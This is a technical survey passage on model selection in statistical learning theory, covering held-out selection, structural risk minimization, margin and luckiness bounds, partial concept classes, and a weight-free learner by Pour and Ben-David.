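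*An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) shows that held-out selection can do much worse than another method only because it trains on $m-t$ of the $m$ examples. No rule can choose a candidate better than the best one available, so the error of held-out selection on $m$ examples is at most the error of any other selection rule on $m-t$ examples, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(m/\delta)/t}$. The other rule must never pick a class whose index is more than polynomial in the sample size. The bound covers a single split, and Kearns and colleagues could not prove it for cross-validation with several splits, whose test sets are not independent.

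### Ordering hypotheses by luckiness

We can also use the sample to order the hypotheses within a class. John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony developed this approach in 1998. A luckiness function assigns each hypothesis a number that may depend on the sample. (Sterkenburg's luckiness argument is different, because there the order of the classes is fixed before the data.)

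The main example is the margin of a linear classifier, the smallest distance $\gamma$ from a sample point to the boundary. Classifiers with a large margin have limited capacity, whatever the dimension of the space. Suppose that $k$ points lie within distance $R$ of the origin, and that for every choice of signs $y_i$ some unit vector $v$ satisfies $y_i\,v\cdot x_i\ge\gamma$ for all $i$. Adding up these inequalities gives $k\gamma\le\|\sum_iy_ix_i\|$. For random signs, the average of $\|\sum_iy_ix_i\|^2$ is $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\le kR^2$, so some choice of signs gives a length of at most $R\sqrt k$. Hence $k\gamma\le R\sqrt k$, and

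$$k\le\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

If $R/\gamma=10$, classifiers with this margin cannot shatter more than 100 points, even in a space with a million dimensions.

The learner sees the margin only on its own sample, where a hypothesis can look lucky by accident. Suppose every label is 1, and define a hypothesis's luckiness as the fraction of points it labels 1. The memorizing polynomial labels all $m$ sample points 1, so it has the highest possible luckiness, and only one labelling of the sample is that lucky. On a second sample of $m$ points, it outputs 0 everywhere. It therefore labels only half of the combined $2m$ points 1, and more than half of all $2^{2m}$ labellings are at least that lucky.

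The smoothness condition excludes such cases. The level of $h$ on a set of points is the number of labellings that hypotheses at least as lucky as $h$ produce there. The condition requires that, with high probability, for every $h$ that fits the sample, the luckiness of $h$ on the sample gives an upper bound on its level on the $2m$ points of the sample and a second sample of the same size. One new point near the boundary can destroy a margin, so the full condition allows us to leave out a small fraction of the $2m$ points, which loosens the bound.

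In the realizable setting, the guarantee then follows by counting. The hypotheses with level at most $2^i$ on the $2m$ points produce at most $2^i$ labellings between them, since the level of the least lucky one already counts all the others. Which hypotheses these are does not depend on which half is the sample. If one of them makes at least $\varepsilon m/2$ mistakes on the $2m$ points, random swaps between the halves put all of its mistakes in the second half with probability at most $2^{-\varepsilon m/2}$. Let $p_i$ be weights for the levels that sum to at most 1. If the smoothness condition holds with probability at least $1-\delta/4$ and no points have to be left out, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every hypothesis that fits the sample and has a level bound of $2^i$ has true error at most

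$$\frac2m\Big(i+\log_2\frac4{p_i\delta}\Big).$$

With 10,000 examples, equal weights, $\delta=0.05$ and $i=100$, this is 2.4%. The user no longer weights the classes but must choose the luckiness function and the level weights in advance.

The constants are much worse for margins. Bartlett and colleagues cite a bound that also allows some sample points to fall short of the margin. Even when none do, with $R/\gamma=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound falls below 1 only after about 28 million examples. Antos, Kégl and colleagues derive other margin bounds in *Data-dependent margin-based generalization bounds for classification*, which the learner can compute from the training data and use to choose among classes.

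### The 1997 experiment on learning intervals

Kearns and colleagues compared three selection rules on a task where they could run ERM exactly and compute every true error. The instances are uniform between 0 and 1, and $\mathcal H_d$ contains the hypotheses that change their label at most $d$ times. The target splits the interval into 100 equal pieces with alternating labels, and noise flips each label with a fixed probability. The main experiment uses a noise rate of 20% and up to 3,000 examples, and each plotted value is an average over ten trials. Other runs use noise rates of 0, 10, 30 and 40% and up to 6,500 examples.

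With $L_S$ for the lowest empirical error in $\mathcal H_d$ and $H(p)$ for the binary entropy $-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, the rules are:

- *Vapnik's penalty:* minimize $L_S+\frac dm\big(1+\sqrt{1+L_Sm/d}\big)$. This leaves out a logarithmic factor in Vapnik's own rule, which made it uncompetitive on this task.
- *Description length:* minimize $H(L_S)+H(d/m)$, roughly the number of bits per example needed to write down the label changes and the mistakes.
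- *Held-out selection:* train on 90% of the sample and choose by the error on the other 10%.

No rule was best throughout. At 20% noise, description length had the lowest error up to almost 1,000 examples, and Vapnik's penalty had the lowest from there to about 2,500. After that, all three rules had similar error. Held-out selection was never the best, but it stayed close to the best rule at every sample size and did much better than each of the other two where that one did poorly.

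The complexities that the rules chose explain the results. Vapnik's penalty chose too few label changes at first and reached 100 at about 1,500 examples. Description length did the opposite and fitted every noisy label. Two neighbouring examples in the same piece have opposite labels with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate, so a perfect fit takes about

$$2\eta(1-\eta)m+100(1-2\eta)^2$$

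label changes, or 676 for 2,000 examples at 20% noise. The description-length score is then about 0.92 for the perfect fit and 1.01 for the correct 100 changes. At 4,000 examples the scores are 0.91 and 0.89, so the rule switches to the correct complexity. At 40% noise the same calculation puts the switch at about 35,500 examples, and Kearns and colleagues found that 15,000 were not enough.

Changing the strength of the penalties did not help. Halving Vapnik's penalty reduced the error on small samples, but the rule then fitted noise on larger samples and took longer to recover than description length did.

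This is a single artificial task, but Kearns and colleagues also prove a general limit for rules that use only the empirical error and the ratio $d/m$. A version of their argument uses two problems. In the first, the true label is always 0, the noise rate is 40%, and the classes are the $\mathcal H_d$ above. The best choice is $d=0$, but a hypothesis with about $0.48m$ changes fits the sample perfectly. In the second, 40% of the instances are one fixed point with label 0, which every hypothesis gets right. The rest are random bit strings labelled by the parity of their first $m/2$ bits, and $\mathcal H_d$ contains the parities of subsets of the first $d$ bits. Every hypothesis with $d<m/2$ has true error 30%, while $d=m/2$ allows a perfect fit and a true error of 0.

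A rule that succeeds on the parity problem must prefer empirical error 0 at $d=m/2$ to empirical error 30% at $d=0$. It must then prefer empirical error 0 at $d=m/2$ to empirical error 40% at $d=0$ as well, so it fits the noise on the first problem. Every such rule therefore loses at least a constant amount of accuracy on one of the two problems, at every sample size. Held-out selection succeeds on both. This does not contradict SRM's guarantee, because the correct parity depends on $m/2$ bits and so changes with the sample size.

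A Rademacher penalty does not solve the parity problem either. Parities of $m/2$ bits can fit almost all coin-toss labels on the random strings, so their penalty is about 0.57. The constant hypothesis 0 has empirical error 0.30 and no penalty, so SRM returns it.

On the original intervals task, however, a Rademacher penalty did well. Lozano, in *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, repeated the experiment at 20% noise with 50 to 2,000 examples and ten trials. The Rademacher rule had a lower error than Vapnik's penalty up to about 1,300 examples and almost the same error beyond that. It matched held-out selection up to about 900 examples and did better with more. Lozano used a single draw of the random signs, which takes two more runs of ERM per class, and left out the factor 2 in the definition of $M_n$. The rule's score is therefore not a guaranteed bound on the true error, so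 the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the penalty than for the theorem.

Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2011) later compared the two measures on linear classifiers in *Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation* and described both as reliable but not tight. They suggested a way to tighten the bounds and reported that the resulting estimates work for choosing a classifier.

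### Choosing under a computing budget

All of these methods train a candidate for every class they consider, which may take too much computation when data are plentiful. Agarwal, Bartlett and Duchi (2012), in *Oracle inequalities for computationally adaptive model selection*, fix the computing time $T$ instead of the sample size. If training a linear classifier on $d$ features takes time $d$ per example, the class can use $T/d$ examples, and its penalty $\sqrt{d/m}$ becomes $d/\sqrt T$, which puts complex classes at a greater disadvantage than under a fixed sample size. Dividing the time equally among $K$ such classes multiplies every penalty by $\sqrt K$. For nested classes, Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by training only on a coarse grid of classes, chosen so that every skipped class lies inside a grid class with at most twice its penalty. If the budget allows a million examples for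 the smallest class and errors are at most 1, the grid has 22 classes, even if the full list is infinite. The result is nearly as good as using the whole budget on the best class, with an overhead that is at most logarithmic in the budget.

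## Learning over a collection of classes without fixed weights

All the rules so far for choosing among infinitely many classes require the user to weight or order the classes before seeing the data. In November 2025, Pour and Ben-David proposed a learner that needs neither weights nor an order. It treats two classes as one if they behave identically on the sample, so 1,000 examples may reduce an infinite list of classes to a few hundred. Each of these gets the same penalty for being chosen among many. The proposal also covers hypotheses that leave some instances unlabelled, for which ERM and the usual form of SRM can fail.

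### Partial concepts

A partial concept is a hypothesis that may be undefined on some instances. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) develops the theory of these hypotheses as a way to express assumptions about the data. For example, a linear classifier with margin $\gamma$ can label the points at distance at least $\gamma$ from its boundary and be undefined closer to it. An instance on which the classifier is undefined counts as a mistake whatever its label, so if the classifier has zero error, the distribution puts no probability within distance $\gamma$ of the boundary.

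A class of partial concepts shatters a set of points if it produces every labelling of the set that leaves no point undefined. The VC dimension is again the size of the largest shattered set. For linear classifiers with margin $\gamma$ on a ball of radius $R$, it is of order $R^2/\gamma^2$, consistent with the earlier limit on how many points such classifiers can shatter.

Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, in both the realizable and the agnostic setting. But ERM may fail to learn such a class. Take 2,000 instances, and let the class contain every hypothesis that labels 1,000 of them 0 and is undefined on the rest. No hypothesis outputs 1, so the VC dimension is 0, and in the realizable setting a learner that always predicts 0 makes no errors. Suppose $D$ is uniform on the 1,000 instances where the target is defined, and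 ERM gets 250 examples. It may return a hypothesis defined on the sampled instances and otherwise only on instances outside the target's 1,000. Since undefined predictions count as errors, this hypothesis has empirical error 0 and true error at least 75%, so uniform convergence fails even though the VC dimension is 0. Any learner that must return a member of the class has the same problem, because it has to guess where the target is defined. In an infinite version of the example, with blocks of growing size, such learners fail at every sample size.

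In this example we could replace the partial class with the total class that contains only the constant 0. Some partial classes have no such replacement, even when their VC dimension is 1. Alon and colleagues prove this with a graph whose edges split into $n$ complete bipartite graphs, each of which joins every vertex in a left group to every vertex in a right group. The instances are the numbers 1 to $n$. Each vertex $v$ defines a hypothesis that labels $i$ with 0 if $v$ is in the left group of the $i$th bipartite graph and with 1 if $v$ is in the right group. If $v$ is in neither group, the hypothesis is undefined at $i$.

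- *The VC dimension is at most 1.* Suppose that vertex $u$ gives instances $i$ and $j$ the labels 0, 0 and vertex $v$ gives them 1, 1. Then the edge between $u$ and $v$ belongs to both the $i$th and the $j$th bipartite graph, which is impossible because the bipartite graphs share no edges. The same argument excludes having both 0, 1 and 1, 0. So the class produces at most two complete labellings of any pair.
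- *Any total replacement is large.* Extend every hypothesis to a total one. Two adjacent vertices have opposite labels at the instance whose bipartite graph contains their edge, so their extensions differ. The extensions therefore colour the graph, and there are at least as many of them as the colours it needs. Results from communication complexity supply graphs for which this number grows faster than any power of $n$. A total class of fixed VC dimension produces only polynomially many labellings of $n$ points, so the VC dimension of the replacements grows without limit.

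Learning a partial class therefore requires a method that does not rely on a total class of limited size. The one-inclusion learner is such a method. It predicts a new label from the labellings that the class produces on the sample and the new instance together. For a partial class, it uses only the labellings that give every point a label. These form an ordinary class on $s+1$ points with VC dimension at most $d$, so the expected error after $s$ examples is again at most $d/(s+1)$ in the realizable setting. Alon and colleagues use it to build an agnostic learner whose sample size is of order $(d\log^2\frac d\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, Zou (2026) removed the factor $\log^2\frac d\varepsilon$ with a different learner, so partial classes need no more examples than total ones, up to a constant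 factor.

### Counting the classes that a sample can distinguish

Let $\mathbb H$ be a collection of classes, finite or infinite, whose hypotheses may be partial. Two classes in $\mathbb H$ are equivalent on a set $U$ of points if they produce the same complete labellings on every subset of $U$. The growth parameter $\tau(m)$ is the largest number of classes in $\mathbb H$ that are pairwise non-equivalent on some set of $m$ points.

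For total classes, we only need to compare labellings of $U$ itself, because these determine the labellings of its subsets. Polynomials of degree at most $n$ produce exactly those labellings of $m$ distinct points that change at most $n$ times from left to right. These sets differ for $n=1,\dots,m-1$, and every $n\ge m-1$ gives all $2^m$ labellings. So $\tau(m)=m-1$ for $m\ge2$, although the list of classes is infinite and their union shatters every finite set.

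The subsets matter for partial concepts. Take the points 0, 1 and 3 on the real line, and let $\mathcal H(r)$ contain every partial concept that never gives different labels to two points at distance $r$ or less. The number of complete labellings is:

| Distance $r$ | All three points | Points 0 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 8 | 4 |
| from 1 to below 2 | 4 | 4 |
| from 2 to below 3 | 2 | 4 |
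| 3 or more | 2 | 2 |

The classes in the last two rows agree on all three points, since the points must all have the same label. They differ on the pair 0 and 3, because for $r<3$ a hypothesis that is undefined at 1 may label 0 and 3 differently. A learner that trains on 0 and predicts the label of 3 may therefore answer differently for the two classes. So these three points distinguish four classes, not three.

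If every class contains a single total hypothesis, $\tau$ is the ordinary growth function of the union. If the collection contains only one class, $\tau(m)=1$.

### The guarantee

Pour and Ben-David prove that there is a learner $A$ such that, for every distribution $D$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_D(A(S))\le\min_{\mathcal H\in\mathbb H}\Big\{\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}L_D(h)+O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log\tau(2m)\big)\log^2m+\log\frac1\delta}{m}}\Big)\Big\}.$$

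In SRM's oracle inequality, each class has its own term $\ln\frac1{w(n)}$. The new guarantee has the same term $\ln\tau(2m)$ for every class, so a class's place in a list doesn't matter. For signs of polynomials and 10,000 examples, $\ln\tau(2m)$ is 9.9 at every degree. With the weights $6/(\pi^2n^2)$, SRM's term is 3.7 for degree 5 and exceeds 9.9 only beyond degree 110, where the VC dimension is much larger than either term. So for this list of classes, the new guarantee is no better than SRM's.

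Another version of the theorem replaces both complexity measures with their values on the sample. For a given distribution $D$, let $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H,D,m,\delta)$ be the smallest number $d$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the VC dimension of $\mathcal H$ on the $m$ sampled points is at most $d$. Define $\tau(m,D,\delta)$ in the same way. The guarantee then holds with $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H,D,m,\frac\delta4)$ and $\tau(m,D,\frac\delta4)$. In the earlier example with ten distinct instances, polynomials of degree 50 have VC dimension 10 on the sample, and the sample distinguishes at most nine degrees. The learner does not need to know either number in advance.

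### How the learner works

We start with one class $\mathcal H$ of VC dimension $d$ and a sample of $m$ examples that some hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ fits perfectly. If we draw $3d$ examples from any distribution over this sample and train the one-inclusion learner on them, its expected error on that distribution is at most $d/(3d+1) < \frac13$. So for every distribution over the sample, some list of $3d$ examples gives a predictor with error below $\frac13$ on that distribution.

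Boosting combines such predictors into one that makes no mistakes on the sample. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a distribution over lists of $3d$ examples such that the predictor built from a random list mislabels each of the $m$ examples with probability at most $\frac13$. If we draw $T$ lists independently from this distribution and take a majority vote of their predictors, then by Hoeffding's inequality the vote is wrong on a given example with probability at most $e^{-T/18}$. If $T>18\ln m$, these probabilities sum to less than 1 over the $m$ examples, so some choice of $T$ lists gives a vote that is right on the whole sample.

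With noisy labels, we apply the same argument to the largest part of the sample that some hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ fits. The vote is right on that part, so it makes no more mistakes on the sample than the best hypothesis in $\mathcal H$. The vote is determined by the class and a list $J$ of $3dT$ examples, called a compression set.

The learner of Pour and Ben-David tries every class and every list $J$ of up to $m$ examples. With $g_{\mathcal H,J}$ for the resulting vote and a constant $c$, it returns the one that minimizes

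$$L_S(g_{\mathcal H,J})+c\sqrt{\frac{\big(\log\tau(m)+|J|\big)\log m+\log\frac1\delta}{m}}.$$

To see why this score is reliable, suppose we fix the positions in the list $J$ before drawing the sample, so that the examples at all other positions are fresh data for the predictors trained on $J$. If two classes are equivalent on the sample, the one-inclusion learner lists the same labellings for both, so their predictors agree on all the fresh examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's argument with a second, imaginary sample therefore works with $\tau(2m)$ in place of the growth function. There are $m^{|J|}$ lists of length $|J|$, and a union bound over them adds $|J|\ln m$ under the square root.

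The penalty depends on the length of the list, not on which class is used. A class that is simple on the observed points fits them well with a short list, so its penalty is small even if its VC dimension is large or nobody expected it to be useful.

The drawback of this method is the two factors of $\log m$ in its bound, one from the number of votes and the other from the union bound over lists. With the constants from the argument above, the complexity term is about $\sqrt{432\,d\ln^2m/m}$. For polynomials of degree 5, where $d=6$, this term falls below 1 only after about 450,000 examples, whereas SRM with Vapnik's explicit formula gave a bound of 0.324 from 1,000 examples.

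*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) proves that total classes have shorter compression sets, with $O(d^2\log^2d)$ examples and $O(d\log^2d)$ extra bits for any sample size $m$. Some partial classes need compression sets that grow with the sample. Alon and colleagues give one of VC dimension 1 for which the length must grow almost as fast as $\log m$.

The search is also infeasible, because a sample of 20 examples has about $10^{26}$ lists of length 20, and the learner must build one-inclusion graphs for each list and each class. Learning one partial class is easier. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) shows that in the realizable setting a learner can learn a partial class with polynomially many calls to a procedure that returns only whether some hypothesis in the class fits a given set of examples.

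### A single split of the sample

The search over all lists is not necessary for the guarantee. Suppose that we train one predictor per class on half of the sample, by the boosting construction above, and return the predictor with the lowest empirical error on the other half. We set the number of training examples for each vote by the VC dimension of the class on the training half, so that equivalent classes produce identical predictors. Given the training half, the whole collection then has at most $\tau(2m)$ different behaviours on the held-out examples and an imaginary second set of the same size. By the bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, the held-out errors of all candidates are therefore within

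$$\sqrt{\frac{16\ln\big(4\tau(2m)/\delta\big)}{m}}$$

of their true errors, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The chosen predictor's true error exceeds that of any other candidate by at most twice this amount.

Adding the error bound that Alon and colleagues prove for the boosted predictor of a single class gives an excess error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)\log^2m+\log\tau(2m)+\log\frac1\delta}{m}}$$

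over each class. The factor $\log^2m$ no longer multiplies $\log\tau$, and the rule does not need $\delta$ as an input. Training Zou's learner in place of the boosted predictor should remove the remaining factor. That requires its predictions to depend on the class only through its labellings of the points involved, which appears to be the case because Zou's construction works with the class restricted to finitely many points.

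This also explains why held-out selection failed earlier, when each class contained one binary digit of the instance. Every labelling of $m$ generic points matches some digit, so $\tau(m)=2^m$. The term $\log\tau(2m)$ then grows linearly in $m$, which makes the bound useless. Without weights, held-out selection works when $\tau$ grows slowly but can fail when it grows exponentially.

### A distribution on which SRM fails

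Pour and Ben-David support their criticism of SRM with a collection on which it does badly. The $n$th class $\mathcal H_n$ has its own two blocks of whole numbers, a lower block from $n^2-n+1$ to $n^2$ and an upper block from $n^2+1$ to $n^2+n$. It contains every hypothesis that assigns 1 to all numbers outside the lower block, with any labels inside it. It also contains one more hypothesis, $h_n^*$, which assigns 0 to the first half of the upper block and 1 to all other numbers. The VC dimension of $\mathcal H_n$ is $n$.

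Let $n$ be even, and let $D$ draw instances uniformly from the upper block of $\mathcal H_n$ and label them by $h_n^*$. Every other hypothesis in the collection outputs 1 throughout that block, so it has true error $\frac12$, and the learner succeeds only if it returns $h_n^*$.

A "standard" SRM learner, in their terms, minimizes the empirical error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}+\log\frac1w+\log\frac1\delta}{m}}$$

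up to constants, where the VC dimension may be measured on the data and the weights are fixed beforehand. The constant 1 has empirical error of about $\frac12$ and a small penalty. The hypothesis $h_n^*$ has empirical error 0, but its penalty is at least of order $\sqrt{\log(1/w(n))/m}$. Since the weights go to zero as $n$ grows, this penalty exceeds the whole score of the constant 1 for some $n$. SRM then returns a hypothesis with error $\frac12$. The argument works for every sample size and every choice of weights, but the bad $n$ depends on both. For a fixed $n$, SRM does find $h_n^*$ once the sample is large enough, as non-uniform learnability requires.

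How far down the list this happens depends mostly on how SRM measures complexity. With 1,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$, constants set to 1 and weights $6/(\pi^2n^2)$, SRM starts to fail at about $n=308$ if the penalty uses the worst-case VC dimension. If the penalty instead uses the VC dimension on the data, which is 1 for $\mathcal H_n$ on this block, only the weight can make SRM fail, and it does so only from about $n=10^{67}$. With this second penalty, about 60 examples are enough for SRM to prefer $h_n^*$ in the millionth class.

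The new learner has error of order $\sqrt{(\log^2m+\log\frac1\delta)/m}$ for every $n$. Pour and Ben-David attribute this bound to the theorem with worst-case complexity, but that theorem contains $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H_n)=n$ and gives nothing when $n$ exceeds $m$. The bound does follow from the version measured on the data. On the upper block of $\mathcal H_n$, all the other classes produce only the constant 1, so a sample distinguishes at most two classes. The VC dimension of $\mathcal H_n$ there is 1, because the constant and $h_n^*$ together give some points both labels. (Their proof has 0 instead of 1, which does not affect the order of the bound.)

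SRM could also succeed if the user added one more class to the list. The hypotheses $h_1^*,h_2^*,\dots$ form a class of VC dimension 1, since their sets of zeros do not overlap. If we add this class with weight $\frac12$ and halve the other weights, the penalty of every $h_n^*$ is about 0.07 at 1,000 examples, and SRM finds $h_n^*$ for every $n$. The example shows that SRM depends heavily on how the hypotheses are grouped into classes, and that the new learner can succeed even when the grouping hides a simple class.

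### Clusterings, forbidden labellings and nearest neighbours

Pour and Ben-David consider collections built from an ordinary class $\mathcal H$ and an assumption about the labels that can hold to different degrees. Each degree gives a class of partial concepts, which are hypotheses from $\mathcal H$ made undefined wherever they would violate the assumption at that degree.

*Hierarchical clustering.* Suppose a tree groups a finite set of instances into clusters. The root contains every instance, each level splits some clusters of the level above, and the leaves are single instances. Let $\mathcal H_i$ contain the partial versions of hypotheses in $\mathcal H$ that never give two labels to the same cluster at level $i$. However many levels the tree has, $m$ sample points occupy between 1 and $m$ clusters at each level, and this number never falls as we go down. If it is the same at two levels,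 both levels group the sample points in the same way, so the two classes are equivalent on the sample. Hence $\tau(m)\le m$.

Suppose that level 500,000 of the tree has 500,000 clusters, but the distribution puts all its probability on 30 of them. The VC dimension of that level on the data is then at most 30. The weight $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ adds 26.7 to SRM's complexity term for this level, while $\ln\tau(2m)$ adds at most 7.6 with 1,000 examples.

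More generally, suppose a rule forbids certain labellings of groups of $k$ points, and each group has a penalty $p$ that measures how strongly the rule applies to it. For a threshold $r$, the class $\mathcal H(r)$ contains the partial versions of hypotheses in $\mathcal H$ that give no forbidden labelling to any group with $p\ge r$. A sample of $m$ points contains $\binom mk$ groups, so the set of constraints on the sample can change at most $\binom mk$ times as $r$ varies. There are therefore at most $\binom mk+1$ classes to distinguish, and $\tau(m)$ is of order $m^k$. Since $\log\tau$ is of order $k\log m$, the guarantee holds for the best threshold $r$ with a complexity term of $(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H(r))+k)\log^2m$. For pairs and 1,000 points, there are at most 499,501 classes to distinguish, and the logarithm of this number is about 13.

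The learner can use any penalty and does not have to choose thresholds from a fixed grid. In one application, from contrastive learning, the groups are triples. If $x^+$ is closer to $x$ than $x^-$ is, then $x$ can share its label with $x^-$ only if it also shares it with $x^+$. This rule applies only to triples inside a small ball, and the learner in effect chooses the ball's radius.

*Nearest neighbours.* The classes in the earlier table are the special case where the rule applies to pairs of instances and forbids different labels, and the penalty is the inverse of the distance between them. If $\mathcal H$ contains all functions, the VC dimension of $\mathcal H(r)$ is the size of the largest set of points with all distances above $r$. Such a set is an $r$-net, meaning that every instance lies within $r$ of one of its points. Its size is at most of order $(R/r)^{d+1}$ in a space of diameter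 $R$ and doubling dimension $d$, which measures how many small balls it takes to cover a larger one. The resulting guarantee is similar to known bounds for nearest-neighbour rules, but does not require knowing the right $r$.

Suppose the instances are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true labels alternate on ten equal pieces. A partial concept in $\mathcal H(r)$ must leave a gap of length $r$ at each of the nine boundaries, so its error is $9r$. The class has VC dimension of about $1/r$. With 10,000 examples and constants set to 1, the minimum of $9r+\sqrt{1/(rm)}$ is 18%, at $r\approx0.007$. Including the factor $\log^2m$ raises the minimum to 80%, at $r\approx0.03$. The class of hypotheses with at most nine label changes has VC dimension 10, and its complexity term without that factor is only 3%. The assumption that nearby points share labels is weak, and in this example the logarithmic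 factors make its guarantee almost worthless.

The assumption is more useful when combined with a class. If $\mathcal H$ consists of polynomials of degree at most 50, the VC dimension of $\mathcal H(r)$ is at most the smaller of 51 and the size of the largest set of points more than $r$ apart. As $r$ goes to 0 the constraint disappears, so the learner also competes with $\mathcal H$ itself. An unhelpful notion of distance therefore worsens the bound by only the logarithmic factors.

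Real-valued functions lead to the same classes. If a function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and its sign predicts the label, we can leave the prediction undefined wherever the function lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. Two points with opposite predictions are then at least $2\gamma/L$ apart. A standard bound for choosing the margin $\gamma$ from the data uses a complexity measure evaluated at $\gamma/32$. Pour and Ben-David point out that in a space of doubling dimension $d$ this can introduce a factor of $32^d$ (32,768 when $d=3$), which their bound avoids.

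### How much the growth parameter gains

The learner does not enlarge the set of non-uniformly learnable classes. Suppose that every class in the collection has finite VC dimension and that $\tau$ grows slowly enough for the guarantee to be useful, and let $\mathcal C_d$ be the union of all classes in $\mathbb H$ with VC dimension at most $d$. On $m$ points, each of these classes produces at most $(em/d)^d$ complete labellings, by Sauer's lemma, and equivalent classes produce the same ones. So $\mathcal C_d$ produces at most

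$$\tau(m)\Big(\frac{em}d\Big)^d$$

complete labellings of $m$ points. Once this number is below $2^m$, the class $\mathcal C_d$ cannot shatter $m$ points, so its VC dimension is finite. If the hypotheses are total, the union of the whole collection is therefore the countable union of the VC classes $\mathcal C_1,\mathcal C_2,\dots$, even if the collection itself is uncountable. The improvement can only be in the sample size.

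Even there, SRM often does better. Suppose $\tau(m)=m^2$ and the comparator lies in a class of VC dimension 6. The bound above implies that $\mathcal C_6$ cannot shatter 34 points, so its VC dimension is at most 33. With 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and constants set to 1, SRM over the classes $\mathcal C_d$ has a penalty of 0.063 for this comparator. The complexity term is 0.47 in the theorem of Pour and Ben-David and 0.23 for a single split. SRM avoids the factor $\log^2m$ because uniform convergence holds for total classes, and its weights add little to the penalty because the classes are ordered by VC dimension.

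A form of SRM works for partial concepts even though uniform convergence is not available. Alon and colleagues give the $i$th class the weight $\frac1{i(i+1)}$ and train a separate learner for it, with an error bound that does not rely on uniform convergence. They then choose the class that minimizes the sum of its best empirical error and that bound. This recovers the margin bounds for linear classifiers without requiring the learner to know the margin. Their method also applies to the classes $\mathcal C_d$, because the count of labellings above concerns only complete labellings.

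Pour and Ben-David object that SRM must first reduce an uncountable collection, such as the $\mathcal H(r)$ for all real $r$, to a list. If a comparator's class falls between two entries of the list, we must use either the smaller entry, which has a larger approximation error, or the larger one, which is more complex. This loss does not occur if the classes are nested and we group them by VC dimension. Let $\mathcal C_d$ be the union of all $\mathcal H(r)$ of VC dimension at most $d$. If $\mathcal C_d$ shatters $k$ points, the $2^k$ labellings of those points come from finitely many of the nested classes. The largest of these classes produces all the labellings, so $k\le d$. The union $\mathcal C_d$ therefore also has VC dimension at most $d$.

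The objection holds when complexity is measured on the data, because the user doesn't know the VC dimension of each class on the sample in advance and so cannot group the classes by it. A fixed list may give a small weight to a class that turns out to be simple on the sample, as in the clustering tree example. The difference there was about 19 units of VC dimension, so the gain from not fixing the weights is real but moderate unless the good class is extremely far down the list.

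Learning also does not require a small $\tau$. Pour and Ben-David construct a collection with $\tau(m)=2^m$ whose union has VC dimension at most $\log m$, so ERM on the union works well. A simpler example is the collection of all nonempty subsets of the class of thresholds. On $m$ points the thresholds produce $m+1$ labellings, so the subsets produce $2^{m+1}-1$ distinct sets of labellings, and the guarantee is vacuous. The union is the class of all thresholds, which has VC dimension 1. It is therefore better to merge the classes into one, which lowers $\tau$ to 1. Merging does not help with the collection of binary digits, because its union has infinite VC dimension. Each digit forms a class of VC dimension 0, so a guarantee with the same penalty for all of them would make the union PAC learnable. No such guarantee exists, and the exponential $\tau$ reflects this.

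## Guarantees that depend on the data distribution

Non-uniform learnability lets the number of examples depend on the comparator, but that number must still be enough for every distribution. Results on penalties measured on the sample show that a class can be much easier to learn under some distributions of instances than under others. Several other definitions let the guarantee itself depend on the distribution, which changes which classes are learnable and how fast.

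### Four orders of quantifiers

In the realizable setting, a data source consists of a target hypothesis $h$ and a marginal distribution $D_X$, from which the instances come. A learner $A$ learns at rate $R$ if its expected true error after $m$ examples is at most $C\,R(cm)$ for every $m$. Here $R$ is a function that goes to zero, such as $1/m$ or $e^{-m}$, and $C$ and $c$ are positive constants. Four definitions differ only in what these constants may depend on:

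$$\begin{aligned}\text{PAC:}\quad&\exists A\;\;\exists C,c\;\;\forall h\;\;\forall D_X\;\;\forall m\\ \text{non-uniform:}\quad&\exists A\;\;\forall h\;\;\exists C,c\;\;\forall D_X\;\;\forall m\\ \text{marginal-nonuniform:}\quad&\exists A\;\;\forall D_X\;\;\exists C,c\;\;\forall h\;\;\forall m\\ \text{universal:}\quad&\exists A\;\;\forall h\;\;\forall D_X\;\;\exists C,c\;\;\forall m\end{aligned}$$

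Ben-David, Benedek and Mansour (1989), in *A Parametrization Scheme for Classifying Models of Learnability*, used uniformity parameters of this kind to organize the existing models of learning. A journal version followed in 1995. In the realizable setting, the definitions make the following classes learnable:

| Constants may depend on | Definition | What is learnable |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | PAC | VC classes, at rate $1/m$ |
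| the target | non-uniform | countable unions of VC classes, at rate $1/m$ |
| the marginal distribution | marginal-nonuniform | finite classes at rate $e^{-m}$, infinite VC classes at rate $1/m$; no fixed rate for other classes |
| both | universal | every class, at rate $e^{-m}$, at rate $1/m$ or arbitrarily slowly |

### Consistency

The weakest guarantee, universal consistency, specifies no convergence rate. It requires only that, for every distribution, a learner's expected true error converges to the lowest error any predictor can achieve. Bousquet and colleagues credit Charles Stone with the first proof, in 1977, that such learners exist. His result covers nearest-neighbour rules, which give a new instance the majority label among the $k$ closest sample points. As the sample grows, $k$ must also grow, but more slowly. If $k$ stays at 1 and 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the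 error tends to 32% instead of the best possible 20%, because the prediction is wrong whenever exactly one of the two labels, the neighbour's or the new instance's, is flipped.

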